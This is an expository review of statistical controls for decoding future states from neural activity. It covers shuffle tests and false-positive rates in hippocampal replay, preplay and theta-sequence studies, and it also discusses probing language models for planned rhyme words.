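# Controls for decoders of future states in brains and neural networks

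## What it means to decode a future state

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts some variable from the recorded activity of a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use decoders to work out where a rat is standing or how a monkey is moving its arm. Researchers who study language models use the same method, which they call probing, to find out what information a network holds partway through a computation. In some experiments the variable is a future one, such as which arm of a maze an animal will enter or which word a model will write later. When such a decoder predicts accurately, researchers often take this as evidence that the animal or the model plans ahead.

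A good score can have other causes, and a control is a comparison designed to rule one of them out. The controls a study needs depend on how its decoder works and how much its authors claim.

### The recordings

In animals, decoders usually work from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. Electrodes implanted in the brain record spikes from dozens or hundreds of neurons, and the experimenter counts each neuron's spikes in short time bins. Much of the work on planning concerns the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on, because it contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. While the animal is moving, the experimenter can accurately decode its position from a population of these cells, as Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry explain in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018).

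Some hippocampal neurons, called "splitter cells", also fire differently at the same spot depending on where the animal came from or where it is about to go. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of studies of these cells, which typically make up 10% to 60% of the place cells active on a stretch of maze shared by different routes. They are obvious candidates for a signal of the animal's next choice.

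A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token position i, each layer ℓ computes a vector of d numbers called the hidden state, usually written h(ℓ,i). In Gemma-3-27B, one of the open models that Ma and Rui studied in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), d is 5,376 and there are 62 layers, so each token has about 333,000 numbers. A researcher can read all of them and rerun the same text as often as necessary, neither of which is possible with a rat's brain.

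### Two invented examples

Two invented cases, simpler than any real experiment, make the procedure concrete.

In the T-maze case, a rat runs up a corridor (the stem) and turns into the left or right arm. Electrodes record 40 neurons during 200 trials, 100 ending in each arm. A decoder predicts the turn from the spikes recorded on the stem, before the rat reaches the junction. It is correct on 140 trials, an accuracy of 70%.

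In the couplet case, a language model receives the line "The fire had died before the storm," and a line break, then writes "but blankets kept the children warm." A linear probe takes the hidden state at the line break, before the model has produced any of the second line, and predicts that line's last word. Suppose the probe is right for 60 of 200 couplets, or 30%.

### Training and scoring

Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, treat decoding as an ordinary regression or classification problem. Each trial becomes an activity vector with N × B entries for N neurons and B time bins, so 40 neurons and five bins on the stem give 200 entries. The researcher then labels each vector, here "left" or "right". A decoder of the future uses the same mathematics as a decoder of the present and differs only in that its labels come from a later moment than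 the activity.

Timing therefore needs care. *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, a study of mice choosing left or right, averages activity over a window that extends half a second to either side of each time point, so a score plotted at 0.3 seconds before the choice draws partly on activity from after it. Language models pose a different problem, because the label has to be the word that the model being studied goes on to write. Ma and Rui generated 1,200 couplets, cut off the second lines and let each model supply its own.

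The simplest decoder is linear. It multiplies every entry of the activity vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sums into probabilities:

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activity vector, W holds one row of weights for each possible label, b holds one constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels receive high probability. A probe is a decoder trained this way on an artificial network whose weights stay fixed.

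Success on the training data means little, because with 200 numbers per trial and 200 trials, a linear decoder can almost always find weights that sort every trial correctly, even if the neurons have nothing to do with the turn. This is called overfitting, and the remedy is to score the decoder on held-out data. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher trains the decoder on 180 trials and tests it on the other 20, then repeats with a different 20 until every trial has been tested once. Glaser and colleagues warn that a researcher who tries many decoders and reports the best test score has overfitted to the test set, even though no decoder was trained on it.

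Accuracy also has to be compared with the chance level, the score that a decoder could reach with no access to the activity. In the T-maze case, chance is 50% only because the two turns are equally common. If the rat had gone left on 140 of its 200 trials, always answering "left" would score 70%. (Balanced accuracy, the average of the score on left trials and the score on right trials, would put this constant answer back at 50%.) For words, the comparison should be based on word frequency. If "night" ended six of the 200 lines in the couplet case, always answering "night" would score 3%, which is the baseline for the probe's 30%. Ma and Rui applied a frequency baseline to ordinary prose and found that their probes did no better than it at a distance of eight tokens. In couplets, where the final word came on average eight tokens after the line break, the probes did far better.

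The remaining explanation is luck. To find out how often a decoder would reach 70% if activity and turn were unrelated, the researcher randomly reassigns the 200 turn labels among the trials, retrains and retests the decoder, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The resulting scores form the null distribution. If the trials are independent of one another, the shuffled scores in the T-maze example cluster around 50%, and about 95% of them are at or below 56%. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real decoder's. If none of the 1,000 shuffles reaches 70%, the researcher reports a p-value of about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

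The more chances data have to pass a test at the 0.05 level, the more likely they are to pass by luck. *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline*, a study of mice in a figure-of-eight maze, divides the maze's stem into 1-centimetre bins and shuffles the left and right trial labels 1,000 times. It classes a neuron as a splitter cell if the difference between left and right trials exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffles in at least one bin. If that threshold applies to each bin separately, a neuron with five independent bins would pass by luck 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Neighbouring bins resemble each other, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%.

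### From prediction to planning

If the 70% accuracy is reliable, it supports the claim that an observer with the recording can predict the turn better than one without it. Mutual information measures this advantage. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. When left and right turns are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If the decoder errs equally often on left and right trials, its output removes about 0.12 bits of that uncertainty.

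Saying that the activity represents the turn is a stronger claim. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, explain why with an example about apples. If ripe apples are usually red, a neural response to redness also carries information about ripeness, so ripeness can be decoded from it. To test whether the response is sensitive to ripeness itself, one holds colour fixed and checks whether the response still distinguishes ripe apples from unripe ones. Their measure for this, conditional sensitivity, is I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), where s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and n is the competing feature. For the rat, s is the coming turn, and n might be its running speed or its previous turn.

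A state can carry information about a feature without representing it. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it but represents only the streets to someone finding their way. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Pohl and colleagues likewise expect a representation to have some use downstream.

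Planning requires the system to use its representation of the future state to choose, not just for some other purpose. The somatosensory cortex, for example, handles touch and the sense of the body's position. Glaser and colleagues note that information about a movement could arrive there before the movement starts, because the motor cortex sends out a copy of its command. A decoder could then predict the movement from activity in the somatosensory cortex. That activity might well represent the movement, perhaps in preparation for how it will feel, but the choice would have been made elsewhere.

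Correlations cannot establish whether a system uses the decoded information, so researchers intervene. In a classic experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, electrically stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion biased monkeys' reports towards that direction. In poetry, the alternative to planning is improvisation, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes as choosing the rhyme word only when it is due. Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires a plan to cause the later word and shape the words that lead up to it. The probe's 30% in the couplet case is compatible with pure improvisation.

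### Rival explanations of a high score

Several things other than a plan can lift a decoder above its null distribution.

The null may be too weak, because a shuffle often destroys more structure than the relation being tested. Real data then stand out only because they are more ordered than the shuffled data. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues give an example from research on replay, brief bursts of activity in which place cells fire in sequence along a path while the animal rests. Reassigning spikes among cells assumes that neurons fire independently, which they don't, and this makes replay too easy to find.

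Slow drift can make unrelated variables correlate. Firing rates and habits both change over a session; a rat may favour the left arm of a maze early on and the right arm later. A decoder can then score well by telling early trials from late ones, and shuffling the trials doesn't reveal this because it removes the drift.

The activity may also reflect the present or the past. A rat that is about to turn left may already be leaning left. In one early study that Duvelle and colleagues discuss, 94% of the place cells active on the stem fired differently before left and right turns, and the share fell to 67% after corrections for speed, head direction and sideways position. In the couplet, the word "storm" leaves few candidates for the ending. The network computes its hidden state from the text so far, so that state can hold no more information about the ending than the text does. This follows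 from a general result in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020).

Alternatively, the hidden state might contain only the identity of "storm", and the probe might have learned from its training couplets that "warm" tends to follow. How much a probe can learn for itself depends on its capacity, and even a linear probe can have a large capacity. Ma and Rui's probe for Gemma-3-27B has a weight for every pairing of a hidden-state entry with a token in the vocabulary, about 1.4 billion weights in all, and was trained on 1,000 couplets.

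Finally, a decoder may find real information about the future that has no effect on what happens. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that networks can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Rats that alternate between the arms of a T-maze without a pause have many splitter cells on the stem (41% to 44% in one study reviewed by Duvelle and colleagues), but they can do this task without the hippocampus. This does not prove that an intact rat ignores the signal from those cells. Ma and Rui tested for an effect directly in language models by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a run that had a different rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, where their probes had found clear information about the coming rhyme word, the swap had almost no effect on the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap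 at the most effective layer redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions.

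## What each shuffle of a spike sequence tests

In the T-maze case, shuffling the turn labels breaks only the link between activity on the stem and the turn that follows. A burst of replay has several kinds of structure that a shuffle can destroy. Some cells fire much more than others, many fire in runs of spikes, cells with neighbouring place fields often fire together, and the burst as a whole may follow a path in order. A significant result means only that the real burst has more of the structure that the shuffle destroyed, which may not be the ordered path.

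### From a burst of spikes to a score

A replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers its path about 20 times as fast as the animal did, according to Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. Because the animal is at rest, researchers have no movement to check the decoded path against and must decide from the spikes alone whether a replay took place. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) compared the common ways of deciding this, and its procedure is typical.

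The first step was to find candidate events. Each was a burst in which the combined firing of the recorded neurons rose more than three standard deviations above its mean while the rat was moving slower than 5 cm/s. The burst had to last between 100 and 750 milliseconds and include at least five active place cells. In most analyses it also had to coincide with a strong ripple, a fast oscillation in the hippocampus's electrical field that often accompanies replay.

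They then cut each candidate into 20-millisecond bins and the track into 10-centimetre bins, and decoded a position for every time bin with Bayes' rule:

P(x|n) = C · P(x) · (∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ) · exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

Here x is a position on the track, nᵢ is the number of spikes that cell i fired in the bin, and τ is the length of the bin. fᵢ(x) is cell i's firing rate at x while the rat is running; plotted along the track, it shows the cell's place field. P(x) is the probability of x before one looks at the spikes, usually the same for every position, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product raises the probability of positions where the active cells have their fields, and the exponential lowers the probability of positions where the total expected firing is high.

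Suppose cell A fires 20 spikes per second at the 50 cm mark and one per second at 150 cm, and cell B does the opposite. One spike from A and none from B makes 50 cm 20 times as likely as 150 cm. Two spikes from A make it 400 times as likely, because the formula treats each spike as independent evidence and multiplies the ratio by 20 each time. Real place cells often fire several spikes in quick succession, so the second spike adds much less evidence than the first.

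The result is a grid of probabilities, with one column for each time bin. Takigawa and colleagues mostly scored it with a weighted correlation, which is the correlation between time and position with each entry of the grid weighted by its probability. A score near 1 or −1 means the decoded position moves steadily along the track in one direction or the other. Another common score comes from trying many straight lines through the grid and finding the one with the most probability close to it. A third score, which doesn't require decoding, is the correlation between the order of the spikes and the order of the cells' fields on the track.

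An event counted as replay if its score beat the scores of at least 95% of 1,000 shuffled versions of that event.

### Five shuffles and their null hypotheses

A researcher can shuffle the spikes or place fields before decoding, or the grid of probabilities afterwards. Takigawa and colleagues compared the first four methods below as tests for replay and kept the fifth for checking the results.

| Shuffle | What it destroys | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
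|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-train shift: slide each cell's spikes in time by its own random amount, within the event | The timing of cells relative to one another | Each cell's pattern of spikes; all place fields | Each cell's timing is unrelated to that of the others |
| Place-field rotation: slide each cell's field along the track by its own random amount | The location of each field | All spike times; the shape of each field | The firing order is unrelated to where the fields lie, and fields can lie anywhere |
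| Place-bin shift: slide the decoded probabilities in each time bin along the track | The decoded position in each bin | How widely the probability spreads within each bin | Every position is equally likely in every bin |
| Time-bin permutation: put the time bins in random order | The order of the decoded positions | The decoded positions themselves | Any bin is equally likely to follow any other |
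| Cell-identity shuffle: swap whole spike trains among cells | The match between spike trains and fields | Every spike train and every field | It makes no difference which cell fired which train |

(The spike-train shift here moves spikes by a fraction of a second. Shifting a recording of a whole session raises separate problems with slow drift, and sequences in moving animals call for shuffles that also keep each cell's timing within the theta rhythm.)

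Real data can violate each of these null hypotheses without containing any replay. *Progress and issues in second-order analysis of hippocampal replay* (van der Meer, Kemere and Diba, 2020) discusses most of them. Place-field rotation treats all locations alike, but real fields often cluster around rewards or the ends of a track. Rotation can also push half of a field off one end of the track and onto the other, so that the cell appears to fire at both ends and nowhere between. The place-bin shift has the same two faults. Swapping cell identities breaks up groups of cells that regularly fire together, so a burst can score higher than its shuffled versions because it contains such a group, even if the cells fired in no particular order. Swapping can also assign a very active cell's spikes to a cell that rarely fires, which distorts the decoding.

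Time-bin permutation seems the most direct test of order because it changes only the order of the decoded positions. Its weakness is that it lets the decoded position jump freely from one bin to the next.

### A five-bin event

Suppose an event has five time bins and contains no replay. The decoded position starts at 100 cm and moves 10 cm forwards or backwards with equal probability at each new bin. Two of the 16 possible paths run straight by chance, including 100, 110, 120, 130, 140.

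This path has a correlation of 1 with time. Five bins can be ordered in 120 ways, and only the original order and its reverse give a correlation of 1 or −1. The p-value is therefore 2/120, or 1.7%, and the event passes the test for replay. Both straight paths pass and the other 14 do not, so the false-positive rate is 2/16, or 12.5%, instead of the nominal 5%.

The test goes wrong because this process could never have produced most of the shuffled orders. For example, the order 100, 140, 110, 130, 120 contains a jump of 40 cm, but the process only moves in steps of 10 cm. Any smooth path looks remarkable compared with such jagged ones.

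Decoded positions in real recordings also move smoothly for reasons unrelated to the order in which cells fire. If a cell keeps firing through three time bins, the decoded position stays near its field for all three, and broad, overlapping fields have a similar effect. The place-bin shift also produces artificial jumps, because it shifts each time bin separately. A spike-train shift mostly leaves each cell's run of spikes intact, so the shuffled events keep much of the smoothness of the real ones, which makes it harder for real events to score higher.

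### How often the tests go wrong

Takigawa and colleagues measured the size of the problem in recordings from five rats over ten sessions. In each session a rat rested for an hour, ran back and forth on two 2-metre tracks it had never seen, and then rested again. The recordings contained 8,485 candidate events from the first rest, 4,643 from pauses on the tracks and more than 14,000 from the second rest.

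The researchers created events that could not be replay by making three copies of each real candidate and shuffling the cell identities in each copy. They then ran the copies through the whole detection procedure. To pass, an event had to score higher than 95% of the shuffles under both place-field rotation and time-bin permutation. Requiring both should, if anything, push the false-positive rate for each track below 5%, but 7.5% of the scrambled events from the tracks passed, as did 8.7% of those from the later rest. Some of the excess may arise because the researchers also tested each half of an event separately, at half the threshold, which gave each event extra chances to pass.

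With two shuffles, restoring a rate of 5% meant lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.032 for events on the tracks and to 0.028 for the later rest. With only one shuffle, which randomised position, the threshold for events on the tracks had to fall to 0.007. The corrected thresholds reversed the ranking of the two methods. At 0.05, about 50% of the real candidates on the tracks passed with one shuffle and 40% with two. At the corrected thresholds, 32% passed with one and 35% with two.

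The choice of score also affected how many scrambled events passed. About 17% passed when the score correlated the order of all spikes with the order of the fields. Using only the median spike from each cell reduced this to between 5% and 6%, presumably because a burst from one cell no longer counted several times. Across all the methods tested, the rate ranged from 2% to 18%. A study that reports replay in 15% of events, against an expected 5%, may therefore not have detected any real replay.

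With two tracks, Takigawa and colleagues could also check events without using their order. For each event, they summed the decoded probability on each track and took the logarithm of the ratio. If the sequence test had labelled an event as a replay of track 1, this ratio should favour track 1. They expressed each ratio in standard deviations of a shuffle that randomly swapped cells' fields between the tracks, then took the average difference between events labelled track 1 and events labelled track 2. With corrected thresholds, most methods gave a difference of about 2 for events on the tracks and about 1 for events during the later rest. For scrambled events, the difference was close to zero, even among those with very high sequence scores.

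Time-bin permutation did badly on this check. Used alone at 0.05, it passed more events than any other single shuffle, but at the corrected threshold it passed the fewest, and those events distinguished the tracks least well. The check also cast doubt on bursts with weak ripples from the later rest. About 20% of them passed at 0.05, but their difference between tracks was near zero. The corrected threshold cut the share to roughly 10%, which is about what chance would produce, since each event has two tracks to match.

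### The reviewers' objection

In the peer reviews that eLife published with the paper, the reviewers unanimously rejected the cell-identity shuffle as a way of estimating false positives. One reviewer argued that bursts without replay may still contain structure that this shuffle removes. A highly excitable cell, for instance, may have several place fields and also fire more during bursts. Scrambled events would then be too easy to reject, so the true false-positive rate would be higher than the estimate. The same reviewer pointed out that swapping fields among cells resembles rotating them, which could make detection methods that use rotation look better than they are. Another objected that each shuffle lets through different false events for different reasons, and that a lower threshold does not address those reasons.

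Takigawa and colleagues simulated ten neurons that fired in random order, with one, two or three spikes each, and mixed these false sequences with genuine ones. With a standard correction for multiple tests, which one reviewer had suggested, about 900 false events passed when the neurons fired two spikes each and about 1,700 when they fired three. With a threshold set from the scrambled events, between 350 and 450 passed in every case. They also scrambled the real data in other ways. Borrowing place fields from a different recording session gave nearly the same false-positive rates as swapping cell identities. Rotating the fields and then testing with field rotation gave a rate of only 5%, because an estimate can be badly misleading when the scrambling matches the test.

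The published paper also narrows the claim, presenting the corrected thresholds as a way to compare methods on equal terms without suggesting that they make any individual event more trustworthy. That seems right. The simulation is a good reason to measure the false-positive rate rather than assume it, but it does not address the point about hidden structure. Neither do the borrowed fields, because they are also assigned to cells at random. The figures of 7.5% and 8.7% are better read as minimum estimates.

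### Replay shared between different rats

One way to avoid the objection is to use real, unaltered recordings in which the effect cannot exist. In 2016, Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry reported that grid cells and place cells replay the same path at the same time. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and fire at several regularly spaced places. In *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) applied similar methods to place cells from five rats and grid cells from five other rats. They paired 1,347 replay events from the place cells with random moments of grid-cell firing, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with new pairings.

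The first method fits a line to the path decoded from the place cells, lays it over the positions decoded from the grid cells, and measures how much probability lies near it. The result was compared with three shuffles. When the shuffle changed which place-cell event was paired with which stretch of grid-cell firing, 56.9% of the repetitions showed significant coordination between rats that had never been recorded together. The figure was 60.5% when the shuffle shifted the grid cells' fields along the track, and 0% when it shifted the grid cells' spikes in time.

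The second method used the line to assign a place to every grid-cell spike, then correlated the resulting map with the cell's map during running. With this method, the shift in time was the worst choice: 73.6% of repetitions were significant, compared with 33.5% for a shift in space. So a kind of shuffle that is entirely safe with one score can be useless with another.

Some of the false coordination came from the layout of the fields. About 21% of pairs of one place cell and one grid cell had significantly similar maps, even though the two cells came from different animals. Place cells also tended to have fields near the ends of the track, and grid cells have so many fields that one often lies near the line by chance.

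Making the replay test stricter only partly reduced false positives. When Trimper and colleagues lowered their threshold for accepting place-cell events from a lenient 0.2 to 0.025, three of the false-positive rates fell, but the highest rose from 73.6% to 85.7%. Requiring the events to pass a time-shift shuffle as well as a space-shift shuffle, along with some smaller changes, cut the first method's rates from 56.9% and 60.5% to 8.2% and 9.2%. The second method's rates fell to 0.5% and 5.0% once they also required at least five grid-cell spikes. Oddly, this spike requirement raised the first method's 8.2% rate to 34.9%.

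Beating one of the unsafe shuffles is therefore very weak evidence for coordination. The 2016 finding could still be true, since its place cells and grid cells were in the same animals and could have been coordinated.

Researchers have not settled on a standard set of shuffles. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest running several kinds and keeping only the events that pass them all. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (2025) requires events to pass a place-bin shift and a time-bin permutation, as well as meet minimum scores and a minimum path length. Those two shuffles share a weakness because they both break up smooth movement from bin to bin. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (2025), a study of rats, uses the cell-identity shuffle to test for replay. This shuffle keeps each cell's runs of spikes intact, but using it as the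 test rules out Takigawa and colleagues' method of estimating false positives, which also swaps cell identities.

### Preplay

The choice of shuffle matters most for the most surprising claims, such as what Dragoi and Tonegawa called preplay in 2011. The review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes how they recorded hippocampal activity before, during and after animals explored a new linear track. In many bursts from before the exploration, cells appeared to fire in the same order as they later did along the track. If so, a path along the track could be decoded from the brain activity of an animal that had never seen it.

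A strong match in the selected events is weak evidence. *Internal operations in the hippocampus* (2013), another review, reports an average correlation of about 0.75 between the later place-cell order and the sequences in preplay and replay, but any procedure that selects events for their correlation will produce a high average. Even in the scrambled data of Takigawa and colleagues, the surviving events had higher scores when the threshold was stricter.

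Silva, Feng and Foster disputed preplay in a 2015 paper, *Trajectory events across hippocampal place cells require previous experience*. Van der Meer and colleagues cite them on the problem of making multiple comparisons. Place cells often fire differently in the two running directions, so a researcher may compare each burst with two templates, which can nearly double the chance of a lucky match. The shuffled data must go through the same comparisons.

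The score may also have contributed. Takigawa and colleagues cite Dragoi and Tonegawa's 2011 paper as an example of correlating the order of all spikes, the method that passed about 17% of their scrambled events. They did not reanalyse Dragoi and Tonegawa's data, where the rate may have been different. But in their own rats, they found no preplay by any method. With corrected thresholds, close to 10% of the bursts from the first rest matched one of the two future tracks, as expected by chance, and the matches did not favour the correct track on the order-free check.

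Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, may have found out why the studies disagree. They reanalysed recordings from four rats, including 6,749 ripple events from sleep before the rats ran on the track. Instead of fitting one straight line to each event, they used a model in which the decoded position can travel along the track, stay put or jump about at random, and can switch between these within an event. The travelling part follows

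dz = λ dt + σ dW

where z is the position, λ is its steady speed, and σ sets the size of the random fluctuations dW. (A model like this favours smooth paths, so comparing it with shuffled data is essential.) For each event, they measured how long the position was travelling and compared this with three shuffles.

In the sleep before running, the real events contained more travel than events with permuted time bins (p < 0.001), but not significantly more than events with swapped cell identities or rotated place fields. Events from awake rest and from sleep after running contained more travel than all three kinds of shuffled events.

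This pattern is what one would expect if the early bursts are smooth but unrelated to the coming track. Permuting the time bins keeps the match between cells and places but destroys smoothness, which gives any smooth burst an advantage over the shuffled data. Swapping cell identities or rotating place fields keeps the spike timing but destroys the match. Preplay is a claim about the match, and the real bursts did no better than chance against these two shuffles. Wu and Wei caution that shuffling time makes the firing of individual cells less smooth and may exaggerate how much sequence the data contain. Failing to beat the other two shuffles does not rule out preplay, but any effect in these recordings must be small. Even against the permuted time bins, the excess of events with more than 100 milliseconds of travel was only 0.64% of all events before running, or about 43 of 6,749, compared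 with 4.21% in sleep afterwards and 16.07% in awake rest.

Comparing sleep before and after a run is itself a useful control, because both periods go through the same shuffle and much of its bias should cancel out. Van der Meer and colleagues report that everyone in the dispute agrees that the match is stronger after experience. The dispute is over how much of a match exists beforehand.

Some preplay, the sequences that appear before a rat first runs on a track, might be ordinary replay of similar places. Wu and Wei note that laboratory rats have usually run along something straight before. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* (2024) tested this possibility with rats raised inside spheres. At 24 days old, before their first run on a straight track, the rats still showed significant preplay of it during sleep. If that result holds up under shuffles that break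 the match between cells and places, memories of other tracks cannot fully explain preplay.

Even then, preplay could occur without foresight. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) describes a simulated network with random connections grouped into overlapping clusters and no built-in map of any environment. Its spontaneous sequences correlate with the order of its place fields in environments it has yet to encounter, because the same connections shape both. A decoder built from those later fields would find a future path in the earlier sequences, although the network had no information about the environment when it produced them.

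## Look-ahead sequences in moving animals

Replay and preplay occur at rest. When a rat runs, a theta rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles per second dominates the hippocampus's electrical field, and place cells fire in order within each cycle. Cells with place fields just behind the rat fire first, and those with place fields ahead of it fire last. A decoder with short enough time bins therefore outputs a position that sweeps from just behind the rat to ahead of it about eight times a second. Each sweep is called a theta sequence. The timing of individual cells may be enough to produce the later part of the sequence, even though it looks like a representation of where the rat is going.

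### How one cell's timing produces a sweep

*Phase Relationship Between Hippocampal Place Units and the EEG Theta Rhythm* (O'Keefe and Recce, 1993) first described phase precession. A place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the cell's place field, a little earlier in each following cycle, and near the start of the cycle as the rat leaves. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019) reports that the shift typically covers about half a cycle on a single crossing, although it can appear to span a whole cycle when data are pooled over many crossings.

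For simplicity, suppose the phase falls evenly from 360° at the entrance of a field to 0° at the exit. Three cells have overlapping fields, each 40 cm long, and the rat is at the 30 cm mark.

| Cell | Field | Share of field crossed | Firing phase | Time within a 125 ms cycle | Centre of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–40 cm | 75% | 90° | 31 ms | 20 cm |
| B | 10–50 cm | 50% | 180° | 63 ms | 30 cm |
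| C | 20–60 cm | 25% | 270° | 94 ms | 40 cm |

The cells fire in the order A, B, C. A decoder assigns each spike to the place where that cell usually fires most, so the decoded position moves from 10 cm behind the rat to 10 cm ahead of it. No cell has received input from another. Cell C fires because the rat is already inside its field, and its spikes decode as "40 cm" only because the field is centered there.

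Chadwick, van Rossum and Nolan (2015), in *Independent theta phase coding accounts for CA1 population sequences*, derived the speed of such a sweep:

v_p = v + λf

Here v is the rat's running speed, λ is the distance over which a cell's phase shifts by a full cycle, and f is the theta frequency. If a rat runs at 40 cm/s, with λ = 40 cm and f = 8 Hz, the sweep moves at 360 cm/s, nine times the rat's speed. In the same model, a sweep can be no longer than one place field plus the distance the rat runs during one theta cycle, or 45 cm in this example.

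### Coordination beyond tuning

The rival hypothesis is that the cells active at one moment help to trigger the next group. Because individual cells are noisy, links between them would make their firing order more precise than each cell's own timing could. To test for this, a control must preserve each cell's relation to position and theta phase while removing any coordination between cells that is specific to a particular theta cycle.

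Foster and Wilson built such a control in 2007. They moved each spike in a sequence to the phase of another spike that the same cell had fired at the same position on a different occasion. The real sequences followed the order of the place fields more closely than the shuffled ones did. They concluded that phase precession in single cells was too imprecise to explain the real sequences.

Chadwick and colleagues checked this reasoning on simulated cells that ignored one another by construction. Each cell fired at random with a rate proportional to

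exp(−(x − x_c)² / 2σ²) · exp(k cos(φ(x) − θ))

The first factor is a place field of width σ centred on x_c. The second makes spikes more likely when the current theta phase θ is close to φ(x), the cell's preferred phase at position x, and k sets the strength of this effect. Foster and Wilson's shuffle lowered the sequence scores of these independent cells too (p < 10⁻⁴⁶). The error came from converting phases back into times. The shuffle measured phase from one theta peak to the next, but placed the moved spike between the two troughs nearest to the original. If the new phase was just across a trough from the old one, the spike could land almost a full cycle from its original time.

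Chadwick and colleagues then wrote a version that compares phases directly, and tried it on simulated recordings. It detected coordination in 81% of the datasets whose cells influenced each other, and wrongly in 26% of those whose cells did not. In real recordings from CA1, the part of the hippocampus that most of these studies use, it found no significant effect across 2,436 candidate sequences (p = 0.28). A null result is about four times as likely from the simulated independent cells (74%) as from the simulated coordinated ones (19%), so this is moderate evidence for independence. It gives little evidence about coordination weaker than they simulated.

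Their second test measured whether the firing of other cells helps to predict a given cell's spikes. An earlier study had found that it does, but had averaged each cell's preferred phase over all running directions. Even after correcting for direction, other cells improved the predictions for independent simulated cells, because running speed changed all their firing rates together. With position, direction-specific phase and speed included, other cells improved the prediction for 84% of coordinated simulated cells, 38% of independent ones and 32.5% of real ones.

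Sequence detection can also produce false positives. When Chadwick and colleagues set k to zero, so that theta had no influence on the spikes, a published detection method still found many significant sequences at high running speeds. The decoded paths also reproduced a reported trade-off in which sequences that reach farther ahead start less far behind. When only a few cells are active per cycle, the method can apparently misclassify the rat's ordinary progress along the track as a sweep.

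### Evidence that would decide

New environments provide a stronger test because place fields rearrange there. Links between cells that supported the old order should interfere with the new one, and they did in Chadwick and colleagues' simulations. Independent cells could produce orderly sequences immediately, provided that each cell starts firing at the same phase when the animal enters its field.

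*Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) reviews evidence against that prediction. Phase precession is present on an animal's first run through a new place, while theta sequences emerge only with experience. Manipulations that reduce theta can also eliminate the sequences while leaving phase precession intact. Phase precession in each cell is therefore not sufficient to produce the sequences, but this doesn't show that cells drive one another. If cell B in the table fired half a cycle later than its rule requires, it would precess normally but fire out of order. Experience might align the cells' phases, after which each could fire independently. Running the corrected shuffle separately on early and late laps, with phases drawn only from the same laps, would help distinguish these possibilities.

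A cell's preferred phase may also vary. *Integration of rate and phase codes by hippocampal cell-assemblies supports flexible encoding* (2024) reports that it shifts with the group of cells active at the time. A shuffle that draws phases from every pass through a position would mix phases from different groups and lower the shuffled data's scores. The resulting difference between real and shuffled scores would count as coordination if other cells cause the shift, but as ordinary tuning if the rat's task or direction causes it.

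The best candidate for coordination among cells may be a pattern that spans cycles. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity alternated between two upcoming maze paths at 8 Hz. In the independent model, a cell's firing depends on position and phase, so it should not favor odd or even cycles. Some cells do fire on every other cycle, but if they did so independently, cells for the left and right paths would fire in the same cycles about as often as in different ones. Shifting each cell's spikes by a random whole number of cycles would test for coordination, because it preserves phase and cycle skipping and disrupts only the alignment between cells.

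### Rats pausing at a choice point

The best-known claim that sweeps reflect deliberation comes from Johnson and Redish (2007). They recorded groups of neurons in CA3, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, while rats ran T-shaped decision tasks, and decoded the rats' position from the spikes at a fine time scale. As a rat made its decision, the decoded position swept down one arm and then the other. The sweeps ran ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which counts against random decoding errors and a memory of the path just taken. The electrical recordings showed strong theta and no sharp-wave ripples, so ordinary replay is an unlikely explanation.

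Phase precession alone also explains these sweeps less easily than those of a running rat. When the rat stands still, the longest sweep that phase precession alone can produce shrinks to the length of a single place field, so a longer sweep must have another cause.

Head movements could produce apparent look-ahead sequences. A rat at a maze junction often looks one way and then the other. If some neurons respond to the direction of its head as well as to its position, the decoded position may jump to the left arm just because the rat is looking left. The control is to compare moments when the head points the same way and check whether the decoded arm still varies.

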